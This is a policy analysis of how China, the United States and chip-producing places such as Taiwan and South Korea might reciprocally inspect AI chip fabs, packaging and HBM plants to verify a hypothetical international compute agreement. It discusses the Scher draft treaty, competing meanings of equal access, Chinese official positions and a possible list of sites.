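# Reciprocal Monitoring of Chip Fabs in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States and China

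## AI chip production and what a mutual compute agreement would monitor

Under reciprocal monitoring, China, the United States and the other places that make advanced chips would let one another check the output of their fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. Each side would accept at its own fabs the same checks it asks for at the other's. The checks would serve to verify a mutual compute agreement, hypothetical for now, in which China, the United States and others limit or track the computing power that goes into AI.

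No regime for reciprocal monitoring of chip fabs exists, and very little has been written specifically about one. Most of the relevant experience comes from inspections of nuclear sites, missile factories and chemical plants, and it applies to fabs only by analogy.

The first difficulty in monitoring fabs is their location. Nearly every advanced AI chip depends on plants run by four companies: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States, which also manufactures in Japan and Taiwan. China would be one of the two main parties to the agreement, but most of the plants worth monitoring are in the United States, in countries allied with it, or in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own. If others want to inspect Chinese fabs, China would probably ask to inspect these plants.

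### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip is a package holding several pieces of silicon made in different factories. The logic die does the computing. A fab prints dozens of logic dies on a single 12-inch wafer, and for the leading AI chips that fab almost always belongs to TSMC. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) and the datasets behind it that TSMC controls about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, meaning the recent manufacturing generations called 3 nm to 5 nm. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats 90% as the middle of a range from 85% to 95%, because analysts who quote the figure may also be counting older 7 nm lines.

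A logic die needs a fast supply of data to be useful for AI. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the die, provides it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the three makers of HBM, and all three have effectively sold out. Micron put the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. By the end of 2025, memory made up roughly two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost.

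The next step is advanced packaging, in which a plant mounts the logic dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that makes the connections between them short and dense. Virtually all high-end AI chips go through CoWoS, TSMC's main version of this step. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS capacity grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a month at the end of 2025.

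Chips are tested twice, first on the finished wafer and again after packaging, before sale. Testing the wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks. Packaging, assembly and final testing together take about eight weeks. The chip then goes onto a board, into a server and into a data centre.

An inspector could in principle count the dies leaving the fab, the memory stacks arriving for packaging, and the packages coming out some weeks later, then compare the totals. They would never quite match, because some dies fail and a failed packaging attempt can ruin good memory along with the die attached to it. The inspector would have to allow for scrap, and an obvious way to divert dies would be to report them as scrap.

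The plants also differ greatly in how much of their work is for AI. The four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The rest went mostly into phones, PCs and networking equipment. The same four companies took nearly all the HBM in the second half of 2025 and between 80% and more than 90% of CoWoS capacity, depending on the Epoch AI analysis. An inspector in a packaging plant would therefore see mostly AI chips, while an inspector in a logic fab would see mostly other chips, including phone makers' confidential designs. That seems like a fairly strong reason to do as much of the counting as possible at the packaging and memory stages, although a count that starts there would miss any dies that went elsewhere after leaving the fab.

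### China's own plants

China has its own producers for each step. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest contract chipmaker, fabricates logic dies for Huawei, which designs the best-known Chinese AI chips. Several newer fabs also reportedly have links to Huawei. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the leading Chinese maker of DRAM, the memory used in HBM stacks.

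Negotiators would want to know early what share of the world's AI chips these plants make, but Epoch AI's data do not include it. The explorer covers the four American designers, and Epoch AI says it does not track Huawei or Cambricon, another Chinese designer. Negotiators also cannot calculate the Chinese share from TSMC's 90%, because that figure covers only capacity at 5 nm and below. SMIC has made Huawei's AI chips largely on a 7 nm-class process, which the figure excludes.

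Until the end of 2024, China bought large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) abroad. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that December, enough for almost 900,000 AI chips at eight stacks per chip. American export controls then effectively closed the market. Some of that memory may still be in warehouses, where a monitor at a Korean fab would not see it.

### Why count at the plant

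Training a frontier AI system takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so people who want to limit AI tend to start with hardware. But chips are widely dispersed once they are sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, examines what it would take to find them. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its survey of large data centres had located the buildings that house only 15% of the world total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

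Larger data centres are easier to detect by satellite. One with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick) draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling plant is visible in satellite images. At 1,000 H100s, the building may have the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket. At 100, the data centre fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

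New chips are easier to track than existing ones because they all have to pass through a handful of plants, which are enormous and very hard to copy in secret. If the count at those plants is accurate, no new chips can slip into hidden data centres, so the search for hidden chips only has to cover those made before the count began. That search is still hard, because the count misses everything that already exists, including memory chips in storage.

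### Article VI of the Scher draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) drafts such an agreement article by article. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think AI far smarter than humans could well cause human extinction, and its terms are correspondingly strict. The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a level that some models had already passed in 2025. It would also require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be housed in a declared, monitored facility.

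Under Article VI, a new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring at plants that make AI chips or might be making them. Monitoring would begin at fabrication and cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM), logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly. It would then follow each chip through sale and transfer until it is installed in a declared facility.

A plant that cannot be monitored, or is not yet monitored, must stop making AI chips until the Technical Body declares the monitoring acceptable. This clause puts pressure on any host (the state or territory where an inspected plant stands) that would rather keep inspectors out. Under the draft's voting rules, an Executive Council oversees the Technical Body, and each Council member can veto the Body's decisions. The Council's only initial members are the United States and China. This appears to let Beijing keep the AI lines at a TSMC fab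 idle by refusing to accept the monitoring there, and Washington could do the same to SMIC.

The Executive Council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose this to prevent a stockpile that would let a country leave the agreement and race ahead before others could react. The cap would allow enough production to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses.

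Sales of AI chips between parties would have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need consensus in the Executive Council, because a chip is useful for a few years while a fab can produce chips for many years. The United States could therefore keep blocking sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China under the agreement, which would matter to Beijing.

Article VI leaves the definitions of an AI chip and an AI chip plant, along with the methods of monitoring, to annexes that nobody has yet written. In discussing precedents, such as the missile-plant inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Scher and colleagues concede that a chip's outward appearance reveals little about what it can do. A page later they call AI chips easy to tell apart from phone chips, since AI chips carry a lot of HBM and have specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.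 The two claims are compatible, but together they make the reliability of any count depend on how much access inspectors get. Inspectors can tell the difference if they may open a package or read its specifications, but probably can't if they may only look at sealed boxes on a loading dock.

The draft's description of the industry is also becoming slightly outdated. According to the draft, most AI chips use TSMC's 5 nm generation, which perhaps two or three plants support, but Nvidia's Rubin chips move to 3 nm, so the list of plants will change. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the agreement.

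### What the technical case leaves out

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements, including the Scher draft. Six include some form of production tracking, but only three include fab inspections, which suggests that monitoring inside fabs has received little attention.

They judge that three measures together would be technically sufficient to track chips today: monitoring of every new chip from fabrication to installation, a presumption against transfers outside the regime, and a halt to production at any fab that cannot be tracked. Secret fabs might one day become feasible if much smaller amounts of computing power became dangerous, but hidden data centres would defeat the regime well before then. If monitoring failed, they argue, governments could fall back on stopping production, because so few plants are involved.

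That fallback is more doubtful than they suggest. A government could switch off a handful of plants, but roughly nine in ten advanced logic wafers go into something other than the big American designers' AI chips, so closing a logic fab would severely restrict the supply of phones and computers. Taipei or Seoul would also have to order the closure, along with Washington and Beijing. Stopping only a fab's AI products would be far less drastic, but verifying that they had stopped would require the inspectors whose absence caused the halt. Threatening to halt HBM lines or CoWoS packaging would target AI chips much more precisely.

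Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, and they warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions may become obstacles before technical limits do. They also do not model how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement. For fabs, these questions look harder than the technical ones. A good method of counting chips is useless if South Korean law bars the inspector, TSMC's customers refuse to have foreigners near their designs, or China will open SMIC only on terms that Taiwan cannot accept.

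### Where US–China talks stand in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risk, but not monitoring chip fabs. At a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue, according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before leaving for China in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was about sharing methods of testing AI models and creating a direct alert channel for serious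 incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Accounts of what they settled on AI differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails", without specifying them. Euronews headlined its report the same day *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

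None of these official statements mentions fabs, chip counts or inspections. The closest they come to a hint is "respect, fairness and reciprocity", a phrase Xi used twice in Shenzhen about the relationship in general and about cooperation on drugs, migration and fraud.

Chips divided the American and Chinese governments as a trade issue when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. New American restrictions on advanced AI chips formed the backdrop to the meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade would be relatively easy to advance compared with AI and semiconductor export controls. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

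## What equal access could mean, and whether China would insist on it

A commitment to reciprocity is hard to turn into an inspection schedule because equal access to fabs could mean at least five different things. A negotiator who secures one of them will usually have to give up another.

### Five meanings of "equal"

Equal access could mean that two governments agree on the same rules for every plant, whoever owns it. It could mean that each may carry out the same number of inspections, or that inspectors cover the same share of each side's output. It could mean that they aim to be equally confident of each other's compliance. Or it could mean trying to equalise the inspection burden, which is the money, time, secrets, security and political standing that a host or company loses through inspections.

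A hypothetical example shows how these meanings of equal access differ. Suppose the large side has ten plants, each making 900,000 AI chips a year, for a total of 9 million. The small side has two plants, each making 500,000, for a total of 1 million.

| Meaning of "equal" | Large side accepts | Small side accepts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rules: four inspections per plant per year | 40 inspections | 8 inspections | The large side hosts five times as many inspectors' visits |
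| Same number: eight inspections each | 8 inspections | 8 inspections | At least two of the large side's plants get no visit that year |
| Same share: half of output covered | 5 plants monitored | 1 plant monitored | 4.5 million chips go uncounted on the large side, 500,000 on the small side |
| Same confidence: at most 100,000 chips missing from the count | A count accurate to about 1% | A count accurate to 10% | The large side needs much more thorough inspections |
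| Same burden, if each inspection costs the large side twice as much | 4 inspections | 8 inspections | Inspectors go least often where most of the chips are |

The small side does best when both sides follow the same rules, because it hosts 8 inspections and carries out 40. The large side would prefer that both have the same number of inspections or the same burden. Each side could honestly defend its preference as fair.

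The most important meaning of equal access is arguably equal confidence that the other side is not cheating, since inspections are meant to detect cheating. But confidence depends on what each side knew beforehand. If the large side's companies publish detailed accounts and the small side's do not, the small side starts with a decent estimate of what the other is doing, while the large side starts with very little information. Equal confidence could then require more inspections per plant on the small side, and its government would surely call that discrimination.

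Even a rule based on "share of output" would have to specify whether output is measured in chips or computing power. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favours export controls, estimates that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and expects that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. At the current ratio, a million of Huawei's best chips would have the computing power of 125,000 to 200,000 of Nvidia's. If inspectors covered half the chips on each side, they would leave far more computing power uncounted on the American side than the number of chips suggests.

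The real case resembles the invented one, with China as the small side, but it is more complicated in two ways. First, the large side includes several countries, so Washington would be offering access to plants in Taiwan and South Korea, which it does not govern. Second, inspectors would want to visit plants that might be making AI chips as well as those declared to be making them. China has many fabs that make less advanced chips, so if the rule covered suspected plants, China could receive more inspectors than its number of known AI chip plants suggests.

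### What Beijing has said about fairness

The argument that China would demand access to foreign fabs rests on three premises. The first is that Beijing will not open its own plants to inspection if others keep theirs closed. The second is that most AI chips come from plants outside China, so Beijing would learn little about what its rivals were doing from a regime that skipped those plants. The third is that Beijing could not learn enough by other means. If all three are true, Beijing has good reason to make access a condition of signing. That it would do so is a prediction, since none of the Chinese statements below mentions access to foreign fabs.

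The official record supports the first premise fairly well, at the level of principle. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the government's first arms control white paper in twenty years, commits China to handling arms control in a "just, reasonable and nondiscriminatory manner" and states its opposition to "exceptionalism, and double standards". Chinese diplomats use similar language about AI. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that foreign minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that a month earlier, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun had tied the AI dialogue to a relationship based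 on reciprocity, while insisting that the UN remain the main channel for governing AI.

A rule that let inspectors into SMIC but not TSMC would be hard to reconcile with any of this, but many other arrangements would be consistent with it, including one with no fab inspections at all. "Nondiscriminatory" also need not mean that Chinese officials enter TSMC. A UN body could send its own inspectors to plants everywhere, and that may be closer to what Beijing would ask for, given how often it insists on the UN's role.

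China's nuclear policy gives a more specific idea of how it bargains as the smaller party. In the white paper, the State Council Information Office assigns "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament to the countries with the largest arsenals. By analogy, the side with the larger chip output would carry the heavier duty. Beijing therefore has one principle that supports the same rules for all and another that supports more obligations for the larger side, and both would favour China in the invented case above.

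But in the same document, China holds that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's conditions, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most in practice. Its leading example is its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, warned that more detailed transparency about the Chinese arsenal was never likely. This is a problem for anyone hoping to count chips in Chinese plants, because a fab inspection would produce the kind of number that China withholds about its nuclear forces.

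The analogy is imperfect because hiding the size of a small arsenal helps protect it from attack, while hiding a chip plant's monthly output does not protect the plant. China has also accepted inspections under general rules. In 1997 it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same inspection rules to declared chemical plants in every member state. This suggests that Beijing can accept foreign inspectors at industrial sites if every other country has to accept them too.

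### What Chinese scholars have proposed

Chinese academics have gone further than their government in supporting verification, though not verification of fabs. The most direct evidence is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November 2026 by the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that brings together Chinese and Western AI experts. The paper argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more risks, because each would have more reason to believe the other was keeping its commitments. Its Chinese co-authors include Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai.

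Shih and colleagues want to turn broad governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They describe three complementary kinds of verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They also call for research on verification tools that both countries trust, and for "mutually acceptable arrangements" worked out with public authorities and industry. Fab monitoring would presumably fall under infrastructure, but the abstract mentions neither fabs nor any demand for Chinese access to foreign ones. The paper shows that researchers from both countries can write about verification together in late 2026, but it is weak evidence about what Beijing would sign.

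Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that, from Beijing's perspective, a system for evaluating AI built around American companies' models is inseparable from those companies' interests, while a Chinese safety pledge that outsiders cannot check does little to reassure Washington. Dong proposes continuous, independent and "jointly designed" verification that protects trade secrets, and cites Cold War on-site inspections as proof that rivals need not trust each other first.

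Dong's objection is about testing AI models, but the same reasoning applied to fabs would rule out a scheme that Washington designed and Beijing merely submitted to. It would not obviously require equal numbers of inspectors, and joint control over the method might satisfy the objection even if the visits were unequal.

Other Chinese scholars doubt that Cold War arms control is the right model. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, an article on the "trap" of comparing AI to nuclear technology, Su and Jia (2025) argue that treating China and the United States like the two Cold War superpowers oversimplifies the world and leaves out everyone else. This criticism applies especially to chips, because the superpowers inspected missile plants on each other's territory, whereas most of the plants in a compute agreement would belong to companies in places that might not take part in the negotiations.

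Lu's earlier work is also a reason not to read too much into the Safe AI Forum paper, because the cooperation described in that earlier work is a much smaller step than monitoring chip production. In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, Lu and Cai (2025) see room to cooperate on safety governance, international standards and stopping the spread of AI weapons. On security matters, they recommend focusing on managing crises.

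### How much China could learn without access

It is safe to assume that companies make most AI chips outside China, even without an exact figure for the Chinese share. TSMC's dominance in advanced fabrication and the performance gap that Feith describes both support this. If a regime covered only Chinese plants, Beijing would therefore disclose its own output without being able to verify anyone else's, and it would learn almost nothing about American computing power.

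Whether China could fill that gap by itself is much less certain. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and espionage, from cooperative ones, in which the inspected state helps to prove its own compliance. They think unilateral methods can reveal the "broad shape" of a country's activities, including its investments in computing and power, but do not reliably reveal what the computers are doing. Their conclusion about computations supports the premise about chip output only loosely, because chips are physical objects made in a few large plants and are easier to estimate from outside than software.

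Chipmakers also publish information about their sales. TSMC reports its revenue every month, and each quarter it breaks the total down by manufacturing generation and broad product type. The three HBM makers report quarterly. Analysts combine these figures with prices and supply-chain reports to estimate how many AI chips the plants make, and China can read those estimates too. Nothing comparable exists for Huawei's chips. China may therefore need less access to TSMC than the United States needs to SMIC, and a negotiator whose only aim was to give both sides equal confidence might give China fewer inspections.

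The objection is a good one, but public estimates are too rough to rely on alone. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025 differ by 10,000 wafers a month. If each wafer yields about 15 finished packages (an assumption, since the number depends on chip size), that gap is 150,000 chips a month, or 1.8 million a year. That would fill 1,800 of the 1,000-chip data centres that look like hotels from above.

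Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI chip production. A price rise can look like extra output, and TSMC's high-performance category mixes AI chips with other processors. Financial auditors check whether the money is real and have little reason to check where the chips went. The figures are useful partly because nobody yet has a motive to distort them for a treaty, and Beijing might reasonably worry that this would change once a hidden batch of chips became strategically valuable. Public accounts could justify fewer inspections or help inspectors decide where to look, but they probably could not replace a count at the plant.

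Another alternative is to check the chips after they leave the fabs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to locate a chip by timing its replies to trusted servers. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The paper rates the method as highly effective and not invasive, and suggests that such tools could later serve international AI agreements. No government yet uses it to verify exports. If American chips reported their locations to a system that China trusted, Beijing would have less need to enter fabs. But the system could not locate a chip that never joined it, so someone would still have to establish how many chips there are, and that means monitoring the fabs.

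### What China might prefer to access

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections that China, as a recognised nuclear power, does not have to accept in full. Beijing therefore has no objection to unequal inspection in general, but it might not accept an arrangement under which it was inspected more than other countries. The countries that accepted fuller inspection under the treaty got something in return.

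There is clearer evidence of what China might want in return than of any wish for access. In June 2026 the commerce ministry urged Washington to "stop its discriminatory measures against China" after a move to tighten chip controls, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). The arms control white paper also objects to the abuse of export controls. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down while the United States kept chips and chipmaking tools from China. The commentator Xiang Ligang called this position contradictory in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), saying that Amodei accepted that slowing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation but still wanted to widen the American lead.

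On this evidence, Beijing is more likely to open by demanding relief from export controls. It might let inspectors into SMIC in exchange for better chips or tools, without asking to inspect TSMC. It could even call the bargain reciprocal, since each side would give up something it valued.

That bargain has two problems. The first is that relief would give China more chips, making it stronger and so less vulnerable to American cheating, but would not help Beijing find out whether the United States was exceeding an agreed limit. That information matters more the tighter the limit is. The second is what Washington would have to give up. McGuire (2025), in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called controls on chipmaking equipment the foundation of all American efforts to protect technology, because controls on chips only work while China cannot make the chips itself. An administration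 that agreed with McGuire might see less harm in letting inspectors count packages at a plant than in selling China the tools to build its own. Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the burden of that choice.

The most plausible forecast is that Beijing would insist on rules that are formally the same for everyone, ask for both access and relief, and trade some of one for more of the other. It seems less likely that Beijing would open SMIC without getting anything in return, or that it would hold out for exactly as many inspections as it accepted.

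China may also refuse the whole idea. In September the minister of state security warned that AI threatened China's political, economic and social stability, even as Beijing dismissed American calls to slow down (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

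Some of this is opposition to being held back while a rival moves ahead, which reciprocal limits would partly address. Gao's objection is broader and would apply even to fair limits. Neither objection disproves the claim about reciprocity, which concerns what China would ask for if it wanted an agreement, but both make it less likely that the question will come up soon.

The current dialogue also shows little sign of heading toward chip monitoring. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts one to two years of work leading to technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures, and considers a single arms control treaty unlikely. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University observed in September that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) proposes an agenda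 that ranges from AI-enabled cyberattacks to emergency contact points but does not include chip monitoring. The Chinese leadership's warmer statements do not change this much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the Scher draft, collected several of them in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), including Xi Jinping's call in July for "technological monitoring" to keep AI under human control. Xi listed it alongside laws and emergency response systems, which suggests he meant safeguards that each country would set up at home.

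Beijing might refuse monitoring indirectly. If it wanted to keep inspectors out of SMIC, perhaps to hide how many of its chips fail, it could demand full access to TSMC and wait for Taipei or Washington to say no. Negotiators could test whether the demand was sincere by offering a trial count at one packaging plant on each side. A government that wanted the information would have reason to accept, even if it kept asking for more.

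## Listing the plants and setting the number of inspections

Even a trial count would require both sides to name a plant, and a full agreement would require a list. The number of plants listed matters almost as much as which plants they are, because several ways of dividing inspections depend on how many sites each side has.

### A possible site list

If negotiators counted a company's plants in one city, or in two neighbouring cities, as a single site, then in late 2026 they would have about 12 sites to list outside China and 6 inside.

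| Operator | Place | What it makes for AI chips | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Tainan and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | Logic dies at 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm; some packaging | Producing; new 3 nm fab due in the first half of 2027 |
| TSMC | Hsinchu and Zhunan, Taiwan | Logic dies at 2 nm; packaging | Producing |
| TSMC | Taichung, Taiwan | CoWoS packaging | Producing |
| TSMC | Taibao, Taiwan | Advanced packaging | Expanding quickly |
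| TSMC | Phoenix, Arizona | Logic dies at 4 nm | One fab producing, others at various stages |
| Samsung | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Memory dies for HBM; logic dies | Producing |
| Samsung | Cheonan and Asan, South Korea | HBM stacking and packaging | Producing |
| SK Hynix | Icheon, South Korea | HBM | Producing |
| SK Hynix | Cheongju, South Korea | Memory dies for HBM; packaging | Producing and expanding |
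| Micron | Boise, Idaho | Memory dies | New fab under construction, first output planned for 2027 |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan | Memory dies for HBM | Producing and expanding |
| Micron | Taichung, Taiwan | Memory dies; HBM packaging | Producing |
| SMIC | Shanghai, China | Logic dies at 7 nm class, including Huawei's | Producing |
| SMIC | Beijing, China | Mostly less advanced logic dies | Producing; share for AI unclear |
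| Fabs linked to Huawei | Shenzhen, China | Logic dies, reportedly at 7 nm class | Reportedly starting up |
| SJ Semiconductor | Jiangyin, China | Packaging similar to CoWoS | Producing |
| CXMT | Hefei, China | DRAM; reportedly HBM | Producing |
| CXMT | Beijing, China | DRAM that could go into HBM | Producing |

The Chinese entries are the least certain. TSMC tells investors where it is building and what each fab will make, while most of what outsiders know about the Huawei-linked fabs comes from press reports. Some of the six sites may make nothing for AI chips, and sites outside the six may make a lot. A truthful declaration from Beijing would therefore be useful even before any inspections.

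Of the 12 sites outside China, five are in Taiwan, four in South Korea, two in the United States and one in Japan. The new Idaho fab has not started production. One of the Taiwanese sites belongs to Micron, which announced in January 2026 that it planned to buy another fab in Taiwan, at Tongluo. An arrangement in Taiwan with TSMC alone would leave out a large part of the output of Micron, one of the world's three HBM makers.

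A list confined to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States and China would also miss packaging plants elsewhere. Micron is building an HBM packaging plant in Singapore, and many chip companies already package and test ordinary chips in Malaysia. A company could avoid inspection by moving its packaging outside the five listed places, without breaking any rule. The parties could discourage this by agreeing to buy AI chips only from monitored plants, wherever those plants are.

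Other plants in the five places could also be listed. Intel makes advanced logic dies in Arizona and packages chips in New Mexico, and Samsung has built a logic fab in Texas. Whether these plants belong on the list depends on what they make for AI, which could change with a single large order.

### How a plant gets on the list

If the Scher draft's unwritten annex listed AI chip plants by name, the list would soon be out of date. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei said the company was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts TSMC's Arizona plan at 12 such facilities. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December, according to GeekRadar's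 *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and has not said when production there will begin.

Plants can also change without any new construction. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips, and it shifts capacity among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines as demand changes. An annex that listed fabs by manufacturing generation could therefore become inaccurate.

A written test would stay current longer than a list of named plants. A plant might count if it can make logic dies at 7 nm or below, stack memory dies into HBM, or join the two in one package. The logic threshold would have to be 7 nm or looser to cover SMIC's production for Huawei. That threshold would also cover fabs that make only phone chips, and their owners would object. Someone would also have to decide whether a plant met the test when its government denied that it did.

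The United States already runs such a list on its own. Its End-User Review Committee, which includes the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, decides which plants in China may receive American equipment without individual licences. In 2025 the committee removed three names without prior notice or public comment, through a two-page rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). Washington has applied similar control to packaging firms. In November 2026 it sharply cut back a fast track for approved firms, according to the Korean trade-press report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). One government can change a list quickly if it controls it alone, but Beijing and Seoul would have little reason to accept a treaty list run that way.

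A joint committee would be fairer but could easily deadlock. If listing a plant needed everyone's consent, a government could keep a suspicious plant off the list by voting no. It would be safer to list a plant when its host declared it or another party presented evidence, and to remove it only by agreement. The host would have to accept a visit or two to a plant listed by mistake, but that is less serious than an omission that could hide a year's production.

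Inspectors must also be able to use their right to visit a disputed plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has long been able to request special inspections under its standard agreements, but it rarely does. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that this is because governments consider such a request appropriate only when there is already credible evidence of a violation. A few guaranteed visits a year to unlisted plants, with no need to accuse anyone, would avoid this problem.

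New fabs are easier to list because they take so long to build. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab by April 2026 and planned to start volume production there in the second half of 2027, according to TrendForce. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the equipment would start arriving in the last quarter of 2026. If a fab were listed when its equipment started arriving, inspectors would have at least six months before it made chips in volume. They could also compare the building with its plans while the rooms were still fairly empty. Baker suggests such checks to detect secret rooms.

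The parties would also have to agree on what counts as one site. TSMC's Phoenix campus is a single entry in the list above. At four visits per site each year, the campus would receive 4 visits a year if it were one site, and eventually 48 if each of its 12 planned facilities were a site. China would have an interest in counting each building in Phoenix as a site, but only each campus in Shanghai. Counting every building that ships wafers or chips through its own loading dock as a site would leave less room for this kind of bargaining.

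### Foreign-owned plants in China

Four plants are hard to assign to either side of the list because they are in China but belong to foreign companies. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, a type of memory that keeps its data without power and that data centres use for storage. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and owns a NAND plant in Dalian that it agreed to buy from Intel in 2020. TSMC makes older logic chips in Nanjing.

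These plants depend on American equipment, and for several years they had standing permission to import it. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, it exempted them. In 2023 it moved them to a broader version of an existing waiver, Validated End-User status, which let suppliers ship most American goods to an approved plant without a licence. In return, the plant's owner had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials.

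The Trump administration called this a loophole and closed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that it would license the companies to keep running their existing fabs in China, but not to expand or upgrade them. The rule removed the Samsung, SK Hynix and former Intel entries, effective 31 December 2025, and the Bureau expected it to add about 1,000 licence applications a year. Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC separately lost its waiver for Nanjing.

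Annual licences then replaced the waivers. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported the approvals for Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC said its own annual licence let suppliers ship to Nanjing without separate applications (Jin and Lee, 2025, *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China*). The new licences limit quantities, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

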